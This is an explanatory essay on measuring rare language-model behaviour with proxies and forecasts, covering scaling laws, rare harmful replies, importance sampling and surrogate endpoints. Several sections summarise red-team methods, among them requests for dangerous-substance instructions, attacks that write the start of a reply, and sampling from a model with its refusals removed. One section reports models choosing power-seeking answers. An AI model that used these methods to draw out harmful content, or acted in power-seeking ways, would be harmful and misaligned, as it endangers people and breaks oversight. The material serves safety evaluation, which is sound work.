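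Patel and colleagues also tried to predict the final accuracy of one model, OLMo-3-7B. For each of ten benchmarks, they fitted a curve relating a proxy to accuracy over the first 80,000 training steps, then used it to predict accuracy after 1.4 million steps. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for predictions from loss on web text and 5.5 for predictions from the amount of training. But the proxy gave the best prediction on only five of the ten benchmarks. On OpenBookQA, a science test, its prediction was off by 6.9 points, while the prediction from the amount of training was almost exact. The method assumes that the relation between proxy and accuracy early in training still holds near the end, and evidence from one model can't show how often it does.

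### Predicting accuracy directly

Once a model scores clearly above chance, a developer may not need a proxy to predict its later accuracy. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue for predicting accuracy directly from the amount of computation used in training. They first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as zero:

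Q′ = (Q − Q_chance) / (1 − Q_chance)

Here Q is the accuracy and Q_chance is the accuracy from guessing. They then fit this formula to the results of smaller training runs:

−log Q′ = A / C^α

C is the computation, and A and α are positive constants that differ between benchmarks. Suppose a model scores 40% on a test with four options. Its rescaled accuracy is (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.20, and −log 0.20 is 1.61. If α is 0.2, using ten times as much computation divides 1.61 by 10^0.2, or 1.58, giving 1.02. That corresponds to a rescaled accuracy of 0.36 and an actual accuracy of 52%.

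Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and predicted the results of runs that used up to 6.7 times as much computation as those used to fit the formula. The average error was 1.5 percentage points. Two other methods, which first predict the negative log-probability of the correct answer and then convert it to accuracy, were off by 4.4 and 4.7 points. These two-step methods sometimes fitted the existing data better but predicted larger models less accurately. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to errors in the first step carrying over into the second.

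This is a good reason to model accuracy directly when accuracy is measurable. Direct modeling doesn't help when scores are at the floor, because Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula without runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. Those results varied too much and disturbed the fit. They also found that predictions become reliable only above a certain amount of computation, which differs between tasks. The formula assumes that the trend above that point continues and that the training data and methods stay the same.

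### Sudden jumps in ability

Floors also matter in a dispute about whether language models gain abilities suddenly. On some tests, smaller models scored near zero and then somewhat larger ones did well. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that all-or-nothing scoring can create such jumps. Suppose a correct answer has ten tokens, and the model has the same probability of getting each one right:

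| Probability per token | Log-probability of the answer | Probability of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −6.9 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | −3.6 | 2.8% |
| 0.9 | −1.1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | −0.1 | 90% |

The model improves steadily on each token, but a test that accepts only complete answers shows almost no improvement at first and then a large jump.

Other researchers think some jumps are real. Krajewski and colleagues cite Du and colleagues (2024), who link these jumps to a model's loss falling below a threshold. A smooth curve of log-probabilities doesn't settle the question, because the two sides may be making different claims. The jump is real for someone who needs complete answers, since the first model in the table gives almost none and the last gives many. But the steady rise in probability per token is evidence against the claim that something inside the model changed abruptly.

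### Three measures of a rare harmful reply

A model can pass a thousand tests and still do something dangerous once in a million requests. Jones and colleagues tried to forecast such failures before they happened. Most of their work concerned requests for instructions for making dangerous substances, 19 in all. For each substance, they had a language model write 100,000 requests, and they measured the chance that each would succeed in three ways:

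| Measure | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of one specific harmful sentence | One run of the model per request | Leaves out all other wordings |
| Probability of an informative keyword in that sentence, given the words before it | One run of the model per request | Assumes that the attacker can write the start of the model's reply |
| Share of sampled replies with useful content | Many full replies per request | Expensive |

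For the third measure, which they considered the closest to their aim, they counted a reply as useful if it contained the keyword. A refusal that mentioned the keyword in a warning would also count, so even this measure is partly a proxy.

### Forecasting from the worst requests

Most requests have almost no chance of getting a harmful reply, but a few have a much higher one. The more requests people make, the higher the largest of these probabilities is likely to be. Jones and colleagues found that it rises in a regular way, which lets them forecast it from a small test set:

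1. Measure the probability p of the harmful reply for each request in the test set.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), which is higher when p is higher.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one find the share of requests that score at least as high. In a test set of 1,000, this is 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 10 in 1,000 for the tenth.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of this share, plotted against the score.
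5. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n, where n is the number of requests expected after release, and convert the score there back to a probability.

The double logarithm in the second step has a simple effect. Along a straight line, every tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the highest log-probability by the same factor. In this invented example the factor is one half:

| Number of requests | Highest log-probability | Highest probability | Source |
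|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −20 | 0.0000002% | Test set |
| 1,000 | −10 | 0.005% | Test set |
| 10,000 | −5 | 0.7% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −2.5 | 8% | Forecast |

A developer who tested 1,000 requests and sampled one reply to each would almost certainly see nothing harmful. But according to the forecast, among 100,000 requests, one will probably produce a harmful reply about 8% of the time.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, which gives a straight line.

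They made three kinds of forecast with this method. One is the highest probability for any single request. Another is the behavior frequency, the share of requests whose probability exceeds a threshold. The last is the *aggregate risk*, the chance of at least one harmful reply when each request gets one reply:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This extends the earlier formula from repeated attempts at one passage to requests with different probabilities. The risk can be high even when no single request is likely to succeed.

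### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with results for much larger sets. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest. The table converts their average errors on a logarithmic scale into factors, so a factor of 10 means the forecast was typically ten times too high or too low.

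| Forecast | Measure | Line through the highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | Specific sentence | 50 | 250 |
| Behavior frequency | Keyword | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 requests | Specific sentence | 20 | 300 |

The line does much better than the bell curve, but a factor of 50 is still a large error. Its forecasts of the highest probability came within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so some of the others must have been very far off. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. A forecast that is too low can make a developer think a model is safe when it isn't.

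These results come from log-probabilities, so they don't show that the method works for harmful replies in general. To test whether it does, Jones and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 replies to each request, or 500 for substances where very few requests succeeded, and counted the replies that contained the keyword. The highest values again fell roughly along straight lines for many but not all substances. Forecasts of the highest probability missed by an average of 17 percentage points, or a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted when the highest probability would exceed one half.

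The factors of 1.5 and 50 are hard to compare, even though 1.5 looks far better. The probability of a specific sentence can be one in a billion, which a sample of 100 replies can't distinguish from one in a thousand. The sampling experiment is good evidence that the forecasts can work for what a model writes, at least when some requests succeed fairly often, but it doesn't test forecasts from requests that almost never succeed.

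Jones and colleagues also forecast whether standing instructions to a model could lead it to choose misaligned actions, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error rose to 14 points when no instructions in the test set had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, which is when a developer would most want a forecast. They note that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what it does in open-ended situations.

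All these forecasts assume that requests after release come from the same population as the test requests. A developer could approximate this for ordinary use by testing on past requests. The assumption is much less likely to hold for misuse, because people whose requests fail will try something else, and Jones and colleagues didn't test the effect of such changes. The method also assumes that the line stays straight beyond the ten points used to fit it. Jones and colleagues tested the method on sets up to roughly a thousand times larger than the test set, so a forecast for billions of requests would extend the line well past anything they checked.

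### Searching for the inputs that trigger a rare output

Under greedy decoding, whether a rare behaviour occurs depends entirely on the input. Suppose the marker word is the most probable first token on one prompt in ten million. Its log-probability on a few prompts won't show how many other prompts would produce it.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* compares ways of estimating this kind of probability. The experiments used three very small models and eight artificial sources of input, such as random English words. To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each source. They picked output tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and gave each method only 65,536 runs to estimate them. Plain sampling with that many runs would usually find no cases.

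The most successful approach was *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from a different source, where the rare output is more common, and then corrects for the change:

P(rare output) = average over the new source of [P_original(input) / P_new(input)], counting only inputs that produce the rare output

Suppose only one word triggers the output, and one in a million of the original inputs contains it. The researcher creates a new source in which one input in ten contains the word, which makes it 100,000 times more common. If 100 of 1,000 new inputs produce the output, each counts as 1/100,000 of a case, so together they count as 0.001 of a case. Dividing by the 1,000 inputs gives an estimate of one in a million.

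In the experiments, two methods used the model's gradients to find a suitable new source. Gradients show how small changes to the input affect the target token's score. The simpler method treated each input position separately and did better on the smaller models. The other accounted for combinations of tokens and did better on the larger ones.

Importance sampling works only if its search finds inputs that trigger the output. If the search misses them, the estimate will probably be zero, as with plain sampling. Another method avoids the search by studying the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. It splits this activity into two parts, assumes they vary independently, and combines every value of one with every value of the other, so 65,536 samples yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, and its accuracy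 depends on how close the two parts are to being independent.

The comparison makes all the methods look somewhat better than they would in practice, because the researchers adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to other tokens whose true probabilities they knew. Someone investigating a new behaviour wouldn't have those probabilities. The "true" probabilities are also rough at the lower end, since a one-in-a-billion output would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs. Finally, each behaviour tested was a single token, while harmful replies usually contain many tokens and come in many forms.

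### Using a less cautious version of the model

Developers often have a version of the same model with less safety training, or can remove much of a model's tendency to refuse. Behaviour that is very rare in the released model may be common in that version. A method proposed in 2026 mixes the two models' scores for each token before choosing the next one:

mixed score = α × score from the original model + (1 − α) × score from the less cautious model

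At α = 0, the text comes from the less cautious model, and at α = 1 it comes from the original. The researcher samples replies at values of α where the behaviour is common enough to count, plots the logarithm of its rate against α, then fits a straight line and extends it to α = 1. If a model complies with a harmful request in 10% of replies at α = 0.6 and in 1% at α = 0.8, the line predicts 0.1% for the original model.

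The method was tested on Qwen 3 4B and a version of that model with its refusals removed. The test used harmful requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100, and the goal was to tell which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 replies. The method did this as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer replies.

The 30-fold saving is for separating two groups of requests, so, like decision accuracy, it is better evidence that the method can rank cases than that it estimates each rate correctly. The groups also depend on an AI judge's labels for the replies. If the judge mislabelled one refusal in 10,000 as compliance, it would count about ten compliant replies in 100,000 refusals, and a request that the model always refused would end up in the wrong group.

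The method assumes that the straight line continues all the way to the original model. Its developers observed this on one pair of models and can't guarantee it for others. The method also works best if both versions fail in the same way. Suppose the less cautious model usually insults people by calling them lazy, while the original very rarely calls them lazy and slightly more often calls them boring. Mixing in more of the less cautious model makes "lazy" more common, and a line fitted to those replies could miss most of the original model's insults.

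### Reaching a rare event in stages

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate rare probabilities without access to the model's internal scores. They looked at two behaviours that waste computing power, writing extremely long replies and repeating the same text. Both have degrees, so the researcher can approach the extreme case in steps. For replies of at least 20,000 tokens, the method works like this:

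1. Create 1,000 random prompts and record the length of each reply.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the longest replies, and use the shortest of these replies as a threshold.
3. Make small random changes to the kept prompts to build a new set of 1,000, accepting a changed prompt only if its reply also reaches the threshold.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until at least a tenth of the set reaches 20,000 tokens.
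5. Multiply the shares from all the stages.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. A tenth of the prompts passed each threshold, and 33.5% of the final set reached 20,000 tokens. The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 0.03%. The method used 3,700 replies. If the estimate is right, plain sampling with the same number would have found only about one reply that long.

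Eshra and colleagues checked the method against plain sampling for two cases of each behaviour, running it five times per case. The average estimate always fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling. This is better evidence for the level of the rate than the check on the mixing method, because it compares the estimated rate with a directly counted one. They limit their claim about accuracy to the range of probabilities that this comparison covered, since plain sampling can't check much rarer ones. The estimates also depend on whether the small changes in the third step explore all the kinds of prompts that cause long replies. If one kind never appears in the early sets, later stages may miss it.

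The prompts are unlike ordinary requests because a random procedure assembles each one from 40 tokens in another model's vocabulary. The choice of that model can greatly change the result. For Qwen3.8-27B, the estimated chance of severe repetition was 5.0% with prompts based on one small model and 0.09% with prompts based on another. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against treating these figures as rates for real users. The figures are more useful for comparing models on the same set of prompts.

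Even then, the comparison can depend on how blocked requests are counted. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6. If none of the blocked prompts counted as a long reply, the 0.03% estimate would rise to about 0.12% when calculated over only the prompts that reached the model.

Working in stages also requires a measure of how close a reply came to the rare event. Reply length is such a measure, but a yes-or-no check for a marker word isn't, because every reply without the word scores the same. A researcher who can read the model's probabilities could instead use the log-probability of the marker word as the first token, and search in stages for prompts on which greedy decoding would begin the reply with that word.

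## Testing a proxy before relying on it

The forecasts and rankings that researchers made from probabilities were only trustworthy where somebody had compared them with direct measurements. A researcher who wants to rely on a proxy can make this comparison herself, on her own model and prompts. She should:

1. Take both measures on a shared random sample of prompts.
2. Report how far the measures agree beyond chance, next to the raw agreement.
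3. Check that the proxy follows the direct measure under the intervention she is studying.
4. Score control strings that the intervention should not affect.
5. Check the range of values in which she will use the proxy.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a model flatters the user. She can measure this directly by sampling a reply to each prompt and having people label it. For a proxy that doesn't require anyone to read replies, she can write one flattering opening and one neutral opening, compute the model's probability of starting its reply to each prompt with each one, and record the flattering opening's share of their combined probability.

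### Agreement beyond chance

She picks 360 prompts at random, takes both measures on each, and counts the proxy as positive when the share is above one half. These are the (invented) results:

| | Proxy positive | Proxy negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply flatters the user | 1 | 17 | 18 |
| Reply doesn't flatter the user | 19 | 323 | 342 |
| Total | 20 | 340 | 360 |

The proxy is useless for telling which replies flatter the user, because it is positive for one in 18 of the flattering replies and the same share of the others. The two measures give similar rates, 5.0% and 5.6%, and agree on 324 of the 360 prompts (90%), but they agree that often only because both are usually negative.

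Cohen's *kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated measures with these totals would match. Both would be positive 18/360 × 20/360 of the time and both negative 342/360 × 340/360 of the time, which adds up to 0.90. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.90)/(1 − 0.90) = 0, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In the misgendering tests on real models, raw agreement was also high, at about 80%, but there was almost no correlation on some datasets.

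*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared raw agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, for 21 language models that judged which of two replies was better. On MT-Bench, a benchmark labeled by human experts, raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points above kappa for every judge, and 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since 85% agreement on two equally common labels would give a kappa of 0.70. Raw agreement also leaves out pairs that the experts called a tie, while kappa seems to include them.

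Rerunning a proxy can't replace comparing it with a direct measure. One of the judges, Qwen 3 8B, gave nearly the same verdicts on each run, but when Norman and colleagues showed it every pair in both orders, it favoured replies in one position about 69% of the time.

Using kappa instead of raw agreement can also change which results look better. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares two automatic classifiers that label a model's written reasoning as faithful or not, where faithful means roughly that the reasoning reveals what influenced the answer. On one type of question, the classifiers agreed 56.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.06. On another, they agreed 50.9% of the time, but kappa was higher, at 0.11.

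*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues against using kappa to choose judges because it can fall sharply when one label is rare. For example, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity has a kappa of 0.88 if half the replies show the behaviour, but only 0.46 if 1% do. The paper instead recommends the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 94% in both cases. For the flattery proxy, this average is 50%, the same as guessing. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* reports raw agreement beside kappa for the same reason. The researcher can avoid the dispute by publishing all four counts, so that readers can calculate the statistic they prefer.

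Low agreement can also come from randomness in the direct measure. Even a proxy that gave the exact emission probability for every prompt would have a correlation of only √ρ with individual replies, where ρ is the correlation between replies to the same prompt. If ρ is 0.3, the maximum is about 0.55. A researcher should judge the proxy's correlation with individual replies against this maximum.

### Drugs that improved the proxy and raised deaths

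A proxy that agrees well with the direct measure can fail when somebody intervenes, as body temperature does when a patient takes paracetamol. Medicine has a long record of such failures because drug trials often measure a *surrogate endpoint*, such as blood pressure, instead of an outcome like death. Using surrogates can make trials shorter and smaller, which saves a lot of money.

One surrogate was the number of extra heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. Survivors with these irregular beats were more likely to die suddenly, and several drugs suppressed the beats, so it was reasonable to hope that the drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients tried up to three drugs, and 75% of them had their extra beats suppressed. Only these patients entered the main comparison, which assigned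 them at random to a drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, were:

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Death from arrhythmia, or cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

Patients on the drugs died 2.5 times as often as those on placebo (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped this part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

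The drugs had suppressed the extra beats, which were the surrogate, in every patient before the comparison began. The correlation between extra beats and sudden death was real, but it came from comparing different patients, and it didn't predict what would happen when a drug removed the beats. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025) calls this the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate but worsens the outcome even though the two are strongly associated.

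### Prentice's criteria

In the same year, Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A variable is a surrogate for an outcome if a test of whether the treatments differ in their effect on the variable is also a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the outcome. Prentice turned this into two main conditions. In simplified form, they are:

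P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

P(outcome | surrogate) ≠ P(outcome)

Under the first condition, once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate value, also knowing the treatment doesn't improve the prediction of the outcome. All of the treatment's effect has to go through the surrogate. Under the second, the surrogate has to predict the outcome. The heart drugs must have broken the first condition, because if they had affected deaths only by suppressing dangerous beats, deaths would have fallen.

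Prentice's discussion of breast cancer screening shows how hard the first condition is to meet. A screening trial could finish sooner if it counted advanced cancers instead of deaths, but the definition of "advanced" would have to satisfy two competing requirements. It has to be broad enough that women without an advanced cancer have almost no risk of dying from the disease, and narrow enough that, among women who do have one, screening makes no further difference to that risk.

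Whether a variable qualifies as a proxy depends on the treatments being compared. Prentice suggests that blood pressure may be a suitable surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Likewise, a log-probability might work as a proxy when comparing two amounts of fine-tuning data, but fail when comparing fine-tuning with a written instruction.

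The researcher can check whether her flattery proxy meets the first condition by grouping prompts with similar proxy scores and comparing their flattery rates before and after fine-tuning. Suppose that among prompts scoring between 0.4 and 0.6, 20% of replies flatter the user before fine-tuning and 35% do afterwards. Similar scores now go with more flattery, so the proxy misses part of what fine-tuning did. Perhaps the model has learned compliments other than the one she scores.

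This check needs plenty of data. A common version, listed in *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of a multiple sclerosis drug, requires the treatment's effect on the outcome to become statistically insignificant after adjustment for the surrogate. A study can meet that requirement merely because it is too small to detect the remaining effect. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for planning trials, describes Prentice's criteria as important in concept but of limited practical use. Statisticians now prefer to collect many trials and check whether the treatments that changed the surrogate most also changed the outcome most. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) calls this approach the gold standard.

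### Changes in implicit bias and changes in behaviour

Psychologists have collected evidence of this kind about *implicit measures*, which record biases in how people respond to a task. For example, someone may sort words faster when flowers share a response key with "good" than with "bad". These measures correlate with behaviour in some studies, and many researchers have tried to change people's scores in the hope of reducing discrimination or addiction.

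*A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. Several kinds of procedure changed implicit measures, by up to about 0.3 standard deviations on average, but their effects on behaviour were mostly trivial. Procedures that directly weakened an association changed implicit measures by 0.23 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.10. Six procedures that made people feel threatened changed behaviour by 0.39 but implicit measures by only 0.05. In the 63 samples with enough data to test whether changes in implicit measures produced changes in behaviour, Forscher and colleagues found no sign that they did.

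This is good evidence against assuming that a procedure which changes an implicit measure will also change behaviour, but it doesn't prove that no such link exists. Only 16.5% of the samples included a measure of behaviour, most studies took place in a single session, and Forscher and colleagues warn that measurement problems could have hidden a real effect.

### Testing a proxy across interventions

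Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, applies the medical approach to language models. Suppose a company changes a prompt or swaps a model, its evaluation score goes up, and it wants to know whether it can release the change without an experiment on real users. Schultzberg points out that even if the company's automated judge agrees with people about individual replies, or its benchmark ranks models the way people do, a change in the score may not predict a change in the outcome. To find out whether it does, the company needs a record of past changes, with each one's effect on both the score and the outcome.

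In studies that edited facts in AI models, for example, the usual test counted most edits as successes, even though many failed when the model answered freely.

For example, Schultzberg used 183 experiments in which the website Upworthy showed readers different headlines for the same article. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. After a correction for noise, differences in rating accounted for only 2.3% of the variance in the headlines' effect on clicks. To keep the risk of choosing a headline that didn't increase clicks to at most 10%, a company would have needed a rating increase of 134 points, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 100. The weak relationship is unsurprising, since the ratings measured clarity and the outcome was clicks. The ratings were already quite precise, so making them more precise would not have helped much.

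The comparison across interventions has its own problems. Noise in either measure makes a relationship look weaker than it is:

observed R² = true R² × reliability of the proxy effects × reliability of the direct effects

Here R² is the squared correlation between the two effects, and reliability is the share of the variance in measured effects that isn't noise. With a true R² of 0.6 and reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the observed R² would be 0.24. Mixing different kinds of intervention can instead raise the observed R². Schultzberg constructs two groups of interventions in which the two effects are unrelated within each group, but pooling the groups gives an R² of 0.81. A researcher should therefore decide which interventions count as the same kind before looking at the results.

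An automated judge can reverse the direction of an effect. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity for good replies from the old version of a product. Its sensitivity is three percentage points lower for the new version. If the true share of good replies rises from 63% with the old version to 65% with the new one, the measured share falls by a quarter of a percentage point.

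The method also needs a long record of past changes. In simulations, Schultzberg set a release rule so that at most 5% of the changes it approved would fail to help users. With 100 past changes, the rule exceeded that limit in 20% of the simulated histories, compared with 6% with 400 changes. Few AI researchers have hundreds of comparable training runs with both measures. A researcher studying one round of fine-tuning should take the direct measure before and after it, on a sample of prompts, and use the proxy to add detail or precision.

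### Control strings

A rise in log-probability may also have nothing to do with the text she chose to score. Part of the marker word's rise from −18 to −9 nats, for example, could come from the model opening fewer replies with "The". Suppose it opened 99.9% of its replies that way before fine-tuning and 90% afterwards. The probability left for all other words would have grown from 0.001 to 0.1. If those words share it in the same proportions as before, each one, including words that never appeared in the training examples, becomes 100 times more probable, a gain of 4.6 nats.

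To measure this, she scores *control strings*, such as unrelated rare words, in the same position. The specific change is the difference between the two gains:

specific gain = gain of the target − average gain of the controls

Comparing the marker word's gain with the controls' gain tests discriminant validity. If the controls gained 4.6 nats, the marker word's specific gain is 9 − 4.6 = 4.4 nats, so it became about 81 times more probable relative to the controls. If they gained 9 nats, she has no evidence that the model learned anything specific to the marker word.

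The controls should have the same number of tokens as the target and a similar log-probability before training. A common word with a log-probability of −2, for instance, cannot gain 9 nats. She should also use many controls, since individual words vary. With 19 controls, a target no different from them would have the largest gain only one time in 20.

Control strings don't show which part of training caused a specific gain. To find out, she can fine-tune a second copy of the model on the same examples with the marker word removed. In the flattery case, she could score other openings that are about as rare as her compliment but neutral in tone. If those gained as much as the compliment, the model may just have become more varied in how it begins its responses.

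### The range of values

A proxy can work over a wide range and be nearly useless over a narrow one. If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, the correlation in a narrower range is

r_narrow = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where r is the correlation over the full range, and u is the standard deviation of the proxy in the narrow range divided by its standard deviation in the full range. Suppose a proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with flattery across models that differ widely. Among similar models whose proxy scores have only a fifth of that spread, the correlation falls to 0.38. The proxy could tell a very flattering model from a blunt one, but it would be a poor guide to the best of five similar training runs.

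The relationship between score and outcome may also be nonlinear. Schultzberg notes that a given increase in score can't always correspond to the same change in outcome if quality has a ceiling, or if users don't notice improvements below some size. Similarly, a given change in log-probability doesn't always correspond to the same change in emission rate, as we saw with the marker word when it was very rare and when it was nearly universal.

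The researcher should therefore sort her shared sample into bands by proxy score and calculate the direct rate in each band. If her conclusion depends on scores above 0.8 and only six prompts score that high, she needs more direct measurements in that range.

A proxy's failure in one setting, like its success, doesn't show how it will perform in another. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly applied the heart trial's results to patients with kinds of heart disease the trial had not studied. Similarly, a proxy that fails on coding requests may still work on medical questions.

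### Combining the two measures

Once she has both measures on a shared sample, she can use the direct measurements to correct the proxy. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method. For an average, it is the same as what survey statisticians call the difference estimator:

estimate = proxy mean on the large set − (proxy mean on the subsample − direct mean on the subsample)

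Suppose that for another model the flattery proxy has a mean of 0.20 on 10,000 prompts. The researcher also draws a random subsample of 500 prompts from the same source and has people label one reply to each. On the subsample, the proxy's mean is 0.19 and 12% of the replies flatter the user. The proxy is too high by 0.07, so the corrected estimate is

0.20 − (0.19 − 0.12) = 0.13

We can also write the estimate as 0.12 + (0.20 − 0.19). This is the direct rate plus one percentage point, added because the larger set of prompts seems to lead to slightly more flattery than the subsample.

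With N prompts in the large set and n in the subsample, the 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √[variance of (proxy − direct)/n + variance of proxy/N]

The labels alone would give an interval of plus or minus 2.8 percentage points. How much the proxy helps depends on how well it predicts the labels. These figures assume that the proxy scores have a standard deviation of 0.2:

| Correlation between proxy and labels | Margin of error | Labels needed for the same precision without the proxy |
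|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.1 points | 430 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 points | 640 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 points | 1,210 |

In the first row, the proxy makes the estimate worse than the 500 labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the adjustment by a weight λ, which the method chooses from the data:

estimate = direct mean + λ × (proxy mean on the large set − proxy mean on the subsample)

Setting λ = 0 removes the proxy's influence, and setting λ = 1 gives the original estimate. With a correlation of 0.2, the best weight is about 0.3, and the margin returns to 2.8 points.

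The estimator rests on several assumptions:

- Both sets of prompts are independent random samples from the same population. A subsample of prompts that looked interesting would give the wrong correction.
- The researcher fixed the proxy without using the subsample. If she chose her flattering opening because it matched those 500 labels best, the proxy will look more accurate than it is.
- The direct measure is correct. If the people who label the replies miss subtle flattery, the corrected estimate will miss it as well.
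- Both samples are large enough for the usual bell-curve approximation. A subsample with no flattering replies at all would break this, so the method doesn't suit very rare behaviours.

The method doesn't assume that the proxy is accurate or that its errors follow a particular pattern. For automated judges, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that it corrects the bias without a separate model of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. A researcher who has to train the proxy on the same labels can use a related method from Zrnic and Candès's *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which they found more powerful than setting some of the labels aside for training.

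She needs a new subsample for each version of the model, because an intervention can change the proxy's error. Suppose that after fine-tuning the proxy's mean rises to 0.30 on the large set. If she reuses the old correction of 0.07, she will report a flattery rate of 0.23. But if a new subsample has a proxy mean of 0.29 and a direct mean of 0.12, the corrected rate is 0.30 − (0.29 − 0.12) = 0.13, which means fine-tuning raised the proxy's mean without changing how often the model flatters.

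### If direct measurement costs too much

Researchers often use proxies because measuring every output directly is too much work, but measuring a subsample takes much less. If two people each spend a minute on each of 500 replies, the labelling takes about 17 person-hours. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) argues for using a subsample to evaluate systems that rank documents, where a small set of human labels can correct a much larger set from an automated judge.

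Proxy scores can't fully replace the labels. With a correlation of 0.5, even unlimited proxy scores would reduce the margin only from 2.52 to 2.49 points, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 labels. Extra money is usually better spent on more labels than on more proxy scores.

She also has to keep taking some direct measurements after the proxy has passed its tests. Schultzberg points out that once a company releases changes based on evaluation scores alone, it stops collecting outcomes for those changes and can't tell whether the scores still predict outcomes. To check, it can run the full experiment on a random fraction of the changes it would otherwise have released without one.

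Sometimes researchers can't directly measure even a small subsample, perhaps because the outcome is years away or the behaviour is too dangerous to elicit. They can still publish the proxy result if they limit their claim to the proxy. For example, they can report that the model assigns a higher probability to a particular compliment, but they would need labels to claim that it flatters people more.

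### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on what the researcher wants to know:

| Purpose | Main measure | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency in use | Emission rate on a random sample of real requests, with the decoding settings that users get | Detector errors. A proxy can narrow the interval if she corrects it with direct labels. |
| Trace of training | Change in the target's log-probability minus the change in control strings | The probability after training, which may still be tiny |
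| Verbatim recall | Probability of the exact text under the decoding settings in use | Near-exact copies, and whether users would supply the necessary prefix |
| Ranking training recipes | A likelihood metric while accuracy is at its floor, then accuracy | Whether the metric ranked earlier recipes correctly at the target size, as in the DataDecide experiments |
| Rare risk | Emission rate if the behaviour is common enough to count, otherwise a forecast or importance sampling | Agreement with direct counts at rates high enough to count, and whether the test prompts resemble those after release |

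A researcher should name her chosen measure as the primary dependent variable before she sees the results, and word her claim to fit it. If she takes two measures and reports whichever one changed, her risk of a false alarm is nearly 10%, assuming a 5% risk on each and independent errors. She can also report the second measure, and should if it disagrees with the first, but the first should remain the headline result.

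For the marker word, the plan might read: "The primary dependent variable is the share of replies to ordinary prompts that open with the marker word, at temperature 1 with no cut-off. The log-probability of the marker word, relative to 19 control words, is secondary." If the log-probability then rises but the rate stays at zero, she should still report the rate as her main result. Readers can also see from such a plan why the number fits the claim. About half of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed gave no evidence of such a fit.
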